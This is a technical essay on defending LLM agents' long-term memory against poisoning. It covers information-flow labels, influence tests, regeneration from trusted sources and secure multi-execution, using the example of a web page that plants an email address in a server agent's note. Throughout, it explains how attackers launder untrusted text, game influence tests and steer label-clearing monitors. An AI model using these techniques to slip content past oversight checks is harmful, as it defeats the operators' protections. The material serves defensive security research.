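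The compiler's objection is that the stranger supplies part of the material under test and can therefore influence the result. If passing the test makes the note trusted, untrusted data has helped to vouch for itself. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* prohibits this in almost the same words and attributes the prohibition to transparent endorsement. In the original paper, however, transparent endorsement is about secrets that the writer couldn't read, and the requirement for a trusted pc is what rules out self-vouching.

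Running the test cannot answer this objection. Two runs are enough to expose a violation of noninterference, but Cecchetti and colleagues show that exposing a violation of robust declassification or transparent endorsement takes four, because the tester has to vary both the secret and the attack. To find out whether strangers can steer the mechanism that clears the label, someone would have to try many pages designed to steer it, not just the one the agent read.

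A defender of clearing the label can reply that the stranger can affect the test's verdict without being able to corrupt it. If the test is accurate, the note passes only when the stranger's page doesn't influence it, so the stranger gains nothing by getting it to pass.

### Password checkers and sanitisers

The defender can also point out that trusted software already releases and endorses data automatically. For example, a password checker compares a stranger's guess with a secret and reports the result, without anyone at the company approving each login.

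Sanitisers do something similar for integrity. A website may pass a visitor's comment through a function that neutralises any code in it, then treat the output as safe to display. Broberg and colleagues describe a program that uses one such function to make user input safe for web pages and another to make it safe for a database. They argue that it makes sense to regard this program as secure, although the policy never allows the raw input to flow directly into the database.

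So the objection to automatic clearing can't be that it is automated, since a person with the right authority has approved the rule that the software applies. Broberg and colleagues separate approving a rule from applying it by distinguishing three levels of a policy. The lowest level lists the flows that the system could ever allow, the middle level selects which of them it currently allows, and the highest governs how that selection may change. An influence test would work at the middle level, and the operator who installs it and sets the threshold would be acting at the highest.

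The operator need not give the test unlimited power either. In the language of Bay and Askarov (2020), in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, a program can declassify data only by presenting an authority value, which works like a key. The rule is

ℓ_from ⊑ ℓ_to ⊔ ℓ_auth,

so the new label and the key together must cover the old label. With three levels, low (L), medium (M) and high (H), and a key for the medium level, the language accepts the first of these lines and refuses the second:

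```
l = decl m to L with auth_M
l = decl h to L with auth_M
```

Every new key must be a weaker version of an existing one. An operator could adapt this scheme to give the clearing software a key that covers only, say, notes about backup times.

When no secrets are involved, the compiler will accept the program if the programmer first endorses the score and then uses it to decide whether to endorse the note. But by endorsing the score, the programmer takes responsibility for the claim that the score is safe to rely on, whatever the page contains. Information-flow control then gives no further reason to reject the program, and what matters is whether that claim is true.

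### The argument after the reply

The password checker shows when such a claim would be true. In the secure version by Cecchetti and colleagues, the program endorses every guess, compares it with the password, and declassifies the result. The stranger's guess decides the outcome, but the stranger can succeed only by guessing correctly.

They also give an almost identical but insecure version, in which the guess is labeled secret. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program may therefore pass the password itself as the guess. The password then matches itself, and someone who doesn't know it gets in. The two versions are equally automatic, and the same trusted programmer could have approved either. The insecure version fails because information from one side of the comparison has leaked into the other. An influence test can fail in the same way if the stranger's address is present in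 the run that was supposed to exclude it, perhaps through an older note.

A sanitiser comes closer to what automatic clearing would do, since it turns untrusted text into text that other software relies on. The guarantee of a properly designed sanitiser covers every possible input, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for a special one. The sanitiser also changes the text where necessary, and the label it grants is narrow. A comment that is safe to display on a web page may still be false, and the program that Broberg and colleagues describe needs a second sanitiser before the comment may enter the database.

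Clearing a label after an influence test can have the third feature if the operator restricts what a cleared note may be used for. It can't have the second, because clearing a label doesn't change the text. It also lacks the first, because each test measures influence for only one page, and no existing test comes with a proof that every page that passes had no influence. Someone who wants to plant an address can keep rewriting a page until the test misses its influence, at least if they can run a similar model and a similar test.

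The remaining argument is narrower than the original one. The danger is that the stranger may be able to find false passes and choose among them, not that software makes the decision or that the stranger's text is one of its inputs. How serious this is depends on how common false passes are, how hard they are to find, and whether anybody is looking for them. Someone who writes an ordinary page about backups has probably never heard of the server agent, and for such pages a false pass is just an error. But the monitor can't tell these pages from the hostile ones, which is why it labelled them all.

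Even with narrow labels, a series of permitted steps can produce a flow that nobody wanted. In another example from Broberg and colleagues, patients let the hospital receive their data while they are under treatment. One patient leaves, a new doctor joins, and the hospital then shares its records with the new doctor. The policy allowed each step when it happened, but the patient never agreed to the result. A system could similarly clear a note only for answering questions, let the agent use it to write a second note, and then send mail based on the second. To prevent this, the monitor would have to apply the first note's restriction to everything the agent writes from it.

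Steering is still possible when a person must make the decision. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* that malicious users may mislead an administrator who acts on partly trusted information into carrying out an attack for them. So a human decision should be tested in the same way as an automatic one, by asking whether it relies on anything the stranger could have arranged.

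### Origin-bound authority for agent memory

Yedidel Louck, a security researcher at Ariel University, applies these ideas to agents in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. He is concerned with laundering, in which text loses its untrusted origin without any trusted decision. He considers three ways this can happen: the agent summarises the text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several untrusted items agree and look like independent confirmation.

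Louck's defence assigns each memory item a level of authority when the agent stores it. Items from the user or a trusted tool may drive actions. The agent's own notes may inform its answers. Items from untrusted sources may do neither on their own authority, though the agent can mention them if it shows where they came from. As with ordinary taint labels, anything derived from an untrusted item inherits its level, including the output of a tool that received untrusted material.

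Before a consequential action, such as sending mail, the monitor picks out the value that matters for security, here the recipient's address. It then works through these steps:

1. If no untrusted memory item suggested the address, allow the action.
2. Otherwise, if at least two independent trusted parties vouch for the address, raise the item's authority and allow the action.
3. Otherwise, if the user has freshly authorised this exact action, use up that authorisation and allow the action once.
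4. Otherwise, refuse.

Two parties count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't draw on the same source of data. The user's authorisation covers one tool, one value and one occasion, so nobody can reuse it or change the value after the user has agreed.

If the server agent's note contains the address from the runbook, the runbook might count as one trusted party. A staff directory that another department maintains from its own records could be the second. The agent could then send the report without asking anyone. This decision is also automatic, but the stranger controls neither party and so can't steer it. Whether the web page influenced the note also makes no difference, because Louck's rule checks whether the address is right according to trusted parties instead of trying to establish where it came from, as an influence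 test does.

If there is no second party, the user has to approve the message. Since the authorisation works only once, a weekly report would apparently need approval every week.

### The three theorems

Louck models a defence as a function D that assigns each memory item x one of three levels of trust: untrusted, agent or trusted. A defence is malleable if some sequence τ of laundering steps can raise an item's level without real consent, that is, if

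D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x) for at least one item x and one sequence τ.

His security property says that no item of untrusted origin may authorise a consequential action unless two independent trusted parties or a fresh user authorisation support it. He then built a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and had software check every state that the model could reach. This gave three theorems about the model:

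- Any defence that decides from an item's content, or from a record of its ancestry that someone could derive from content, is malleable and allows a violation of the security property.
- Without labels fixed to origin at the time of writing, a violation is possible.
- With such labels, and with Louck's rule for raising authority, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a violation.

To extend the third theorem beyond this small model, Louck had the software check that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. He argues, partly by hand, that this holds for any number of memory items and sessions, and leaves a complete machine-checked proof to future work.

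The first theorem, as worded, appears to cover a rerun test. If the model and its random choices are fixed, the influence score depends only on the texts involved, so a defence that relies on the score bases its decision on content. If the system saves the verdict as "this note does not derive from the page", that record of ancestry is also derived from content.

The proof covers less than the wording suggests, because it doesn't show that a rerun test would fail. In Louck's model, laundering changes an item's text and its recorded ancestry, and the defence reads only those two things. Nothing in the model corresponds to running the agent again. In the violation that the software found, an untrusted item arrives, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on the paraphrase. A rerun test would probably catch this, because without the untrusted item the agent would have nothing to paraphrase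 and would write something else.

His definition of malleability still applies. It requires only one item and one sequence, so a test is malleable if an attacker can produce a single false pass by laundering. Any practical test with a threshold above zero probably allows one. However, the definition does not distinguish a test that fails once in a million attempts from one that fails half the time. It can establish that a test offers no guarantee, but an operator deciding whether to accept some risk also needs to know how often the test fails.

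The security property doesn't settle the dispute either. Under Louck's rules, the server agent's note has an untrusted origin if the page was among its inputs, whether or not the page influenced it. Removing the note's label and then acting on the note would violate the property even if the test had correctly found no influence. But someone who thinks the label is inaccurate in that case would already reject the property.

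### How the defences performed

Louck tested his defence and three others on eight models from six companies, in scenarios such as payments, purchases and settings changes. The table gives percentages pooled across the models. The last column covers legitimate actions that only an untrusted source supported, where a low figure means the system asked for confirmation first.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed actions that went ahead |
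|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Tracking ancestry | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Louck's defence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Louck's tests of his own defence, none of the 192 direct attacks succeeded, nor did any of the 192 attempts at each of the three kinds of laundering. With samples of that size, the true success rate for each type of attack could still be as high as about 2 percent. Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted parties had corroborated.

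Using three of the models, he also examined what happens when a system that tracks ancestry can't tell where an item came from. If the system allowed the action anyway, 78 percent of attacks laundered through summaries succeeded. Refusing stopped all of these attacks but also blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was unclear. Attacks through a trusted tool succeeded 74 percent of the time under both policies. An influence test needs a similar policy for scores close to the threshold, and these results suggest the choice matters a great deal.

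Scoring the content did no better when Louck varied the threshold. A language model rated each item for maliciousness, and the only threshold that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action missed 26 percent of the attacks. A rerun test uses different evidence, so these figures don't predict its error rate.

Louck designed both the benchmark and the winning defence, and he built the competing defences himself from published descriptions. One of them, modelled partly on the work of Costa and colleagues, treats everything in memory as clean, so it was bound to fail against poisoned memory. The zero attack success rates for Louck's own defence are nearly as predictable, because its rule refuses exactly the actions that count as successful attacks. These results mainly confirm that the software applies the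 rule correctly. But he also reproduced four attacks that other researchers had published, which succeeded 38 percent of the time against undefended agents and never in 1,152 attempts against his defence.

All these results assume that the monitor labels origins correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted source, the monitor labels whatever that source sends as trusted. Louck simulated this on three models and found that compromising one party was not enough to defeat the rule, but when two independent parties were compromised, 67 percent of attacks succeeded.

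The main benchmark also gives each memory item a known origin, so it is little help in estimating how often a working agent would mix trusted and untrusted material in one note, or how many confirmations it would then need from users. Louck acknowledges that nobody has measured how often two independent trusted sources are available for routine actions.

Finally, the defence protects the agents' actions but not their answers. Untrusted memory often biased the answers under every defence, including Louck's. If an employee asks the server agent where backup reports go, it may repeat the stranger's address, and the employee may then send the report there by hand.

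## Writing the text again from trusted sources only

An operator can avoid the dispute over the server agent's note by discarding it and having the agent write a new one without the web page. Nobody then needs to know whether the page influenced the old wording. Siddiqui and colleagues built a working system based on this idea, called an influence-based label propagator, and published it in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025. The system includes an influence test, but passing it never makes the original text trusted.

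### How the label propagator works

The system starts with a request x, a set of labelled documents C, and an answer y that the model wrote after reading all the documents. Combining the documents' labels gives a label L. For any less restrictive label L′, let C[L′] be the documents that L′ permits. In the server example, C contains the runbook and the web page, while C[trusted] contains only the runbook.

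The test compares how well the two sets of documents predict the answer. Siddiqui and colleagues call L′ λ-similar to L if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C[L′]) ≤ λ.

Here λ is a tolerance that the operator chooses, and U is the negative of the model's perplexity on the answer. For an answer of n tokens,

U(y | x, C) = −[P(y₁) × P(y₂) × … × P(yₙ)]^(−1/n),

where each probability takes into account the request, the documents and the tokens so far. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a model that is certain of every token has a perplexity of 1. The condition allows perplexity to rise by at most λ when the model loses the untrusted documents.

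The 20-token note from the earlier example has a probability of 0.020 with the page and 0.018 without it. Removing the page raises its perplexity from 1.216 to 1.222, so it easily passes at the tolerance of 0.2 used in the experiments with agents. Because perplexity averages over the whole text, a text can pass even when the probability of one word, such as an address, changes greatly.

With only two labels, one comparison is enough. With more, the system starts from the most restrictive label and tries less restrictive ones, continuing downwards from each label that passes. This search may end with more than one label. In one of the paper's examples, a question about two people can be answered from documents A, B and C, or from A and D. Neither set contains the other, so the search should return both labels and let the application choose.

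Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search finds every such label if extra documents never make the model worse at predicting the answer. Irrelevant documents sometimes make real models' predictions worse, so in practice the search is a heuristic.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the request using all the documents.
2. The search finds less restrictive labels under which that answer is still nearly as likely.
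3. The application picks one of these labels, and the model answers again, seeing only the documents that the label permits.
4. The system returns the new answer with the new label.

### Why the last step matters

The rerun makes this procedure safe. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that their test can be wrong and that an attacker can manipulate it, but they point out that an error can't put untrusted material into the returned text, because the model that wrote the text was never given any. The new text may still be wrong or useless.

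The test only predicts whether the new answer will be about as useful as the old one. As Siddiqui and colleagues note, an operator who knows in advance that an answer must be trusted can skip the test and give the model only trusted documents from the start. This keeps the guarantee. An operator who runs the test but skips the rerun is again clearing labels automatically and loses the guarantee.

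Testing is useful when nobody knows yet how the text will be used. Siddiqui and colleagues' examples are emails that people forward beyond the original recipients and stored answers that a system reuses for later questions. Agent memory has the same problem, since the agent writes a note before anyone knows which later session will use it.

Other designs can use the same method. Costa and colleagues say their framework could accommodate it, though they leave it out for simplicity. *RTBAS* (2025) also looks for the parts of the context that an action depends on and masks selected regions. In all these systems, something else still has to enforce the label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) criticizes the label propagator on this point, because it computes labels but does not itself carry out privacy checks.

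### What the experiments found

Siddiqui and colleagues ran their experiments on the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a model family from 2023. The results may not hold for today's much stronger models.

The first dataset contained invented social security numbers and dates of birth, spread over 128 documents. For each of 64 questions, the model received 14 documents, each with its own label, which gives 16,384 possible combinations. The search found exactly the right combinations for 86 percent of the questions with each model. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2 percent of questions with the smaller model and 13 percent with the larger one.

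The second dataset paired 240 trusted news articles with untrusted articles on similar subjects, and GPT-4 wrote 3,465 questions and answers about them. In 647 cases, the ordinary rule of combining all the labels would have been too strict. In both datasets, the researchers tested the prepared answers, not text that Llama 2 had written.

The third dataset is closest to the server agent. It has 40 conversations in which an assistant searches the web, emails or a calendar and receives two documents. In half of the conversations, the trusted document is enough to answer the question. For example, when a user asks for the population of New York City, a trusted result gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. The results below come from testing the assistant's own answers.

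In the table, "Improved" is the percentage of answers that could have had a less restrictive label and received one. The paper defines "Missed labels" as the percentage of improved labels that left out an untrusted source the answer needed.

| Dataset | Model | Improved | Missed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, all relevant articles supplied | 7B | 57 | 23 |
| News, all relevant articles supplied | 70B | 39 | 19 |
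| News, articles found by a search tool | 7B | 50 | 30 |
| News, articles found by a search tool | 70B | 40 | 26 |
| Agent conversations | 7B | 85 | 6 |
| Agent conversations | 70B | 95 | 10 |

The last column matters most for deciding whether to clear labels. When the system regenerates the answer, a missed label lowers the answer's quality somewhat. If the system had instead cleared the original answer's label, each missed label would have marked text that depended on an untrusted source as trusted.

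The news figures may also understate the problem. With two labels, every error is either a missed improvement or a wrong one. When it had all the relevant articles, the smaller model chose the right label for 74.69 percent of answers, which leaves 877 errors if that score covers all 3,465 answers. About 280 of these were missed improvements, so the other 597 should be wrong improvements. The model made only 367 correct improvements, so about 62 percent of the labels it improved would be wrong. The same calculation gives 67 percent for the larger model.

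Dividing the missed labels by the 2,818 answers whose labels couldn't be improved gives 21 and 19 percent, close to the published rates of 23 and 19 percent. The paper may have used that denominator for the news articles, despite its stated definition. If so, anyone who had cleared the original answers would have been wrong more than half the time.

The dataset is a rough guide in either case. Siddiqui and colleagues say that the automatically written questions lowered its quality, so some apparent errors may be faults in the dataset. It also records which articles could support an answer, not which ones influenced it. If both articles contain a fact and the model takes it from the untrusted one, a trusted label still counts as correct. That standard is right for regeneration, which needs only a sufficient trusted source, but it is too lenient for clearing.

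In the agent conversations, the missed labels were 1 of 18 improved labels for the smaller model and 2 of 21 for the larger. With samples this small, the true rates could be as high as about 27 and 30 percent. The errors disappeared when the researchers tested ideal answers instead of the model's own. They found that in nearly all the errors, the model couldn't answer the question even with every document available. A failed answer may not have depended on the untrusted document, so we can learn little from these three cases about how often clearing would go wrong.

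Siddiqui and colleagues also checked whether regenerated answers in the agent conversations were still good. They compared each answer with the ideal one using ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. When the trusted document was enough, regeneration raised the score by 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.025 for the larger. When the untrusted document was necessary, regeneration lowered the score by 0.34 and 0.31. These results support regeneration where good trusted sources exist, but they come from only 20 conversations of each kind.

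ROUGE-L is too loose a measure for notes like the server agent's. A new note with the right wording but the wrong email address still matches on eight of its nine words and scores 0.89.

### Secure multi-execution

A similar method already existed for ordinary software. In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens (2010) consider a script in a webmail page that reads a user's email and sends the text to an outside server by putting it in the address of an image. They prevent this by running the script twice. One run can read the email but can't request the image. The other can request the image but receives an undefined value in place of the email, so it can't leak the text.

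Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, define the general method in one line:

ME[p](x) = ⋃ { p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ : ℓ is a label }.

The system runs the program p once for each label ℓ, on x↓ℓ, the part of the input that ℓ permits. From each run, it keeps only the output intended for that label, written @ℓ, and combines these outputs. In the server example, the agent would write its trusted note in a run in which it had read only the runbook.

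Devriese and Piessens prove two theorems about this method for a small deterministic language. The first is that every program run this way satisfies noninterference, even if an observer can time the program. The second is that if a program already satisfied noninterference, the method doesn't change its output in runs that finish. The first theorem corresponds to the guarantee of Siddiqui and colleagues. The second has no counterpart for a language model, because a language model doesn't satisfy noninterference. The influence test compensates for this by estimating how much worse the answer will be.

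Comparing the runs can still be useful. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld (2013) check whether the public output of the restricted run matches what the full run would have published. If it doesn't, the program would have leaked a secret. The restricted run supplies the output either way, so the comparison can detect a leak but can't release anything from the full run. An agent's operator could similarly use an influence test to flag pages that seem to be steering the agent.

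The method takes a lot of computation when there are many labels. Algehed and Flanagan prove that any enforcement method that treats the program as a black box and leaves secure programs unchanged needs time exponential in the number of principals (the people or organisations that the labels distinguish). The label propagator has a similar worst case when every document has its own label. The server agent needs only two labels, trusted and untrusted, so regeneration adds one scoring pass and one new answer.

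### When trusted sources are not enough

Regeneration can't recover a fact that only an untrusted source contains. In one of the news examples, the model has to name the new fruit-inspired iPhone colours. The untrusted article lists five, from Cherry to Grape, but the trusted article mentions only a red iPhone, so the model can't give the expected answer from the trusted article alone.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes the same limit for agents that browse. Its method hides content that strangers could have written. This works when the agent only has to navigate a site or read trusted pages, but not when it has to compare product reviews or read a forum. For those tasks, the method uses an isolated model, as the planner of Costa and colleagues does. The isolated model can answer with a yes or no, a number, a date or an option from a fixed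 list. In one version, it can also return free text, but only if the user approves it.

The server agent could get the backup hour from the web page this way, as a number, but the user would have to approve the address. The restricted format keeps the stranger from inserting an instruction, but the hour could still be wrong, so the monitor should keep the taint label on it.

When a source's trustworthiness is unclear, leaving it out is safer than including it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that masks untrusted regions of a screenshot before the main model sees it. Masking a trusted region by mistake may leave the agent unable to read a button, but failing to mask an untrusted one would let an attacker in. Regenerating text from a document wrongly labelled as trusted would do the same, because the guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Siddiqui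 and colleagues assume that they are, and suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label.

The request itself may also be tainted, which is a harder problem. The rerun removes documents but keeps the request x. If the agent writes its note halfway through a session, x may include earlier replies, plans and tool calls that the agent wrote after reading the page. One of these may contain the stranger's address. Another may contain only "save a note about where reports go", which looks harmless but may exist only because the agent got the idea from the page.

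Siddiqui and colleagues let earlier model outputs count as documents, so a careful implementation can label and remove them too. But without them, the agent may no longer have an instruction to write a note. And if the page prompted the agent to write the note, a version rewritten from trusted sources would still be untrusted under the rules of *SPA*.

The thorough solution is to go back to the user's last trusted request and redo all the work from there without the page. This takes more work than rewriting one note, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be repeated safely. The agent must also choose its trusted documents without the stranger's influence. If a search tool returns only ten results, someone who publishes enough pages on the subject may keep the runbook out of them.

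### What a stranger can still influence

Once the system has chosen a label, the new note depends only on documents that the label permits. But the system chooses the label by testing a draft that the stranger may have shaped. With two labels, the stranger can affect whether the agent produces a trusted note, which is at most one bit of influence per note.

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can add distracting material that stops the system from improving a label. They treat this as a loss of usefulness, but it could also affect security. Suppose the runbook says that nobody may change the address for reports without phoning the security team. An attacker who can't write to trusted memory might still keep a note of this rule out of it by adding such material.

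Rafnsson and Sabelfeld label a message's presence and content separately, because it may be safe to reveal that a message exists but not what it contains. A regenerated note needs the same distinction for trust. Its content comes from trusted sources, but the stranger may have influenced whether the note exists. If trusted memory contains no note about a rule, a later session shouldn't conclude that the rule doesn't exist.

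Finer labels give the stranger more influence. Suppose the runbook says to send reports to an outside contractor's address, and a separate trusted document corrects this to the operations team's address. The stranger's page leads the agent to use the old address in its draft. The correction doesn't make that draft more likely, so the search may choose a label that allows the runbook but not the correction. The new note then contains the wrong address, even though the model saw only trusted text when it wrote the note.

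An operator can prevent this by fixing the label in advance, as secure multi-execution does. Whether or not the draft passed the test, the agent would write a trusted version from all the trusted documents and keep the draft separately with its taint label. If the reason for writing the note is also trusted, the stranger cannot influence the trusted version's content or, in principle, whether it exists. In practice, the page might still stop the agent from finishing its work. Even the formal guarantee for programs that call language models in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) excludes what a stranger can affect or learn through whether a program finishes.

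Selecting among several reruns gives the stranger another way to influence the text. A single rerun may be awkwardly worded or leave out a detail, so a programmer might have the model write many versions from the runbook and keep the one closest to the original. Every version comes from trusted sources, but the choice among them depends on the original, which the stranger may have shaped.

Siddiqui and colleagues use only one rerun and don't analyse this case, but a short derivation gives a limit. Let W be the web page, and let Y₁, …, Y_N be N versions that the model writes without it. The system keeps version number K. The versions are independent of the page, so the kept version can carry information about the page only through the choice of K:

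I(W; Y_K) ≤ I(W; K | Y₁, …, Y_N) ≤ log₂ N.

With 1,024 reruns, the limit is 10 bits, enough to choose one of 1,024 different notes.

What the stranger can do with those bits depends on what the model would write anyway. If a single rerun has probability q of producing a particular kind of note, the chance that at least one of N independent reruns does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose the runbook mentions both addresses, and one rerun in a thousand uses the contractor's. If the page makes the agent choose that address in the original text, keeping whichever of 1,024 reruns is closest to the original raises the chance of storing it from 0.1 percent to about 64 percent. An address that appears nowhere in the runbook is much harder to introduce. If the model would invent it in one rerun in a billion, the chance that it appears in any of 1,024 reruns is about one in a million.

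The protection disappears if a program can rerun the model as many times as it takes for the new note to match the old one exactly. As long as the model has any chance of writing the stranger's text, the program will eventually return that text with a trusted label. Keeping the first rerun avoids this problem, as does choosing between reruns by a standard that ignores the original, such as how closely each one follows the runbook.

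### Repeating and vouching

Siddiqui and colleagues say another advantage of their method is that a trusted source can endorse untrusted information by quoting or repeating it, without any special procedure. In their example, an assistant at first finds a potentially dangerous command only in an untrusted source, so its answer is untrusted. After a university's IT administrator confirms the command, the assistant can get it from a trusted source, and the answer becomes trusted.

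This works in their example because the administrator meant to approve the command. But people also quote things to question them or warn against them. If the administrator writes "Several students have asked about this command. Do not run it", the email contains the same command and has the same trusted label. A rerun limited to trusted documents will include the email, and a model that summarises it badly may store the command without the warning.

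Sometimes the repetition is unintentional. A stranger might email the company's help desk and receive an automatic reply that quotes the message in full. If the mail system labels emails by their sender, the reply counts as internal. The server agent can then discard the web page, write its note from the reply, and store the stranger's address as trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues could answer that their guarantee assumes correct labels and that the automatic reply is mislabeled. That defends the guarantee, but not the claim that repeating text amounts to endorsing it. To label the reply correctly, the mail system would have to mark the quoted part as untrusted even though a trusted sender repeated it.

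*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of repetition. In its design, the monitor divides the prompt into blocks and attaches a fixed note to each. The note on web content includes the rule that "being referenced by another block does not make it authoritative". That rule is right for the administrator's warning, but a note in a prompt works only if the model follows it.

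*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests stronger evidence for relaxing a label, such as signed documentation or a code change from an authenticated maintainer. A signature shows who issued a document, and publishers usually want people to follow the instructions in their official documentation. But signed documentation can also quote a dangerous command as an example of what to avoid. If the administrator is to endorse an address, it would be safer to have them approve it for sending backup reports, and to record the approval separately from any text that mentions the address.

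## Whether an unchanged output shows that a source had no influence

An operator needs to know whether the web page shaped the server agent's note before clearing its label, but not before regenerating the note. Getting the same note with and without the page is far from enough to show that the page had no influence.

### What a proof would have to cover

For a language model, the strict standard is probabilistic noninterference. Let t be everything trusted that the agent receives, including the runbook and the task, and let w be the untrusted page. The agent meets the standard if

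P(note = n | t, w) = P(note = n | t, w′)

for every t, every possible note n and every pair of pages w and w′.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a theorem about the influence of untrusted inputs in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. In LLMbda, every value has a label, as does the conversation with the model. If two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, any output without the untrusted label has the same distribution in both, with an allowance for runs that never finish. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code.

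The allowance is small when most runs finish. Garby and colleagues show that the statistical distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 1 percent of runs fail to finish with one page and 3 percent with another, the distance is at most 0.02.

LLMbda keeps the untrusted label on anything the page could have affected, so the server agent's note would keep its label too. A program can remove the label only with an explicit endorse command. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value can't leak secrets, but their guarantee against untrusted influence no longer covers the endorsed value. A program that endorsed notes after an influence test would therefore rely on the test alone for that protection.

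An agent may be less useful without endorsement. On banking tasks, an LLMbda agent using the model Qwen3.7-plus succeeded in 36 of 48 harmless runs when its code could endorse data and 30 of 48 when it couldn't. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

### What a test covers

An influence test compares the actual page with only one or a few substitutes, though a page of just 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. If the test scores the existing note instead of generating new ones, it also covers only one possible note.

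Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that a system violates probabilistic noninterference exactly when its protected inputs can have a causal effect on the relevant outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. One such effect is enough to show a violation, but showing that there is no violation requires ruling out an effect for every pair of inputs.

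They also prove that no method can reliably certify noninterference just by interacting with a system from outside. Whatever responses the tester sees, a different system could have given the same ones and still be open to influence. The theorem assumes that the tester can't reset the system, as when researchers study Google's advertising. An operator with a private copy of a model can reset it and could in principle try every page up to a given length, though in practice there are far too many.

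Inspecting the model's attention doesn't solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues prove that small changes to part of a prompt, such as the page, have no first-order effect on a transformer's output if no later position attends to that part. But models attend at least slightly to everything in the prompt, and they also prove that a source that receives very little attention can still decide the output.

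### The reply that only this page matters

A defender of removing the label can reply that noninterference is the wrong standard, because the operator wants to know whether this page shaped this note, not whether another page could have. Suppose the agent copies any email address it finds on the web, but this page contains none. The agent fails noninterference because a page with an address would have changed the note, yet the address in this note came from the runbook.

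This is a good answer for a single note. But the operator is setting a rule that clears every note that passes the test, and a stranger can keep rewriting a page until the resulting note passes. The rule therefore has to be safe for every page a stranger could choose.

That doesn't mean that anyone has to test every page in advance. Let P_w(n) be the probability that the agent writes note n after reading page w, and let P₀(n) be the probability when nothing untrusted has affected the run. Suppose the system clears a note only if

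log P_w(n) − log P₀(n) ≤ ε.

Every cleared note then had a probability with the page of at most e^ε times its probability without it. Adding these probabilities over any set B of harmful notes gives

P(the agent writes a note in B and the system clears it) ≤ e^ε P₀(B).

If ε is 0.7, a stranger can at most about double the chance that a harmful note enters trusted memory in this way. The limit holds for any page the stranger chooses, because each one has to go through the test.

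This supports a weaker claim than the original argument makes. The page may have had some influence, but cleared notes are only slightly more likely to be harmful than notes written without the page. If ε is small enough, that could be enough for the operator.

The tests described so far don't meet the conditions for this limit. The probabilities must come from the model that wrote the note, the score must cover the whole note rather than be averaged per token, and the stranger must not have influenced the comparison run in any way. The last condition is especially easy to break.

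### Two pages with the same address

Suppose the agent reads two untrusted pages, and both say that backup reports go to an outside contractor's address. The runbook doesn't mention this address. If the tester removes only one page, whichever it is, the agent still finds the address on the other, so the note doesn't change. Both pages therefore pass the test, and the system removes the taint label from the note even though the address came from untrusted pages.

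Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and each would have broken it alone, the window would still have broken had either one been missing. A simple counterfactual test therefore implies that neither stone broke it. A related problem, called preemption, arises if the agent stops searching after reading the first page but would have found the second had the first been missing. Only the first page influenced the output, yet removing it would leave the output unchanged.

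Duplicated content causes serious errors in practice. When Xu and colleagues tested prompts containing duplicates, removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 54.0 to 68.8 percent, while their attention-based tool reached 99.0 to 100.0 percent. The NeuroTaint system in *Ghost in the Agent* also neutralises sources one at a time. It reports both sources when an action needed both, but it can miss both when either would have been enough.

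The best fix is to remove all the untrusted material at once. Ten pages can form 1,023 groups, but only the group of all ten has to be tested to clear the label. If the note changes, the tester won't know which page was responsible, so the label has to stay. The method also requires the monitor to recognise every copy of the untrusted material. If an internal help-desk reply quotes the stranger and carries a trusted label, the address will still be in the comparison run.

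If the runbook instead gives the same address as the page, the note should pass even if the model copied the address from the page. That result is safe as far as the address is concerned, because the agent would have had it without the page. But the test shows only that the page was unnecessary, and the page may still have influenced the note.

### A substitute that suggests the answer

Some tests replace the page instead of deleting it, and the replacement can affect the result. Suppose the runbook doesn't give the hour of the backup, and the agent took 02:00 from the web page. The tester substitutes another page about backups, which also recommends 02:00 because it is a common choice. The note stays the same and passes the test, although the hour came from an untrusted web page in both runs.

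Even a deliberately neutral substitute conveys information. An agent might use the runbook's address for the reports if it never searched, but leave the address out after reading NeuroTaint's message that a search found nothing, because it concludes that nobody has set one. The note would then fail the test because of the substitute.

The length of the substitute text can also affect the result. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, the first version of the test replaced private reasoning with text of a different length. This shifted the positions of all later tokens, which can change their probabilities even when the model can't see the replaced text. In the direction where little influence was expected, the measured rate fell from 5.1 percent to 2.0 percent once the lengths matched.

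Štorek and colleagues make much smaller changes, and with these the score can be close to zero when the page has made the model nearly certain of its answer. Such certainty is common. Xu and colleagues found that in one in five outputs from Qwen3-8B, the chosen tokens had more than 99 percent of the probability.

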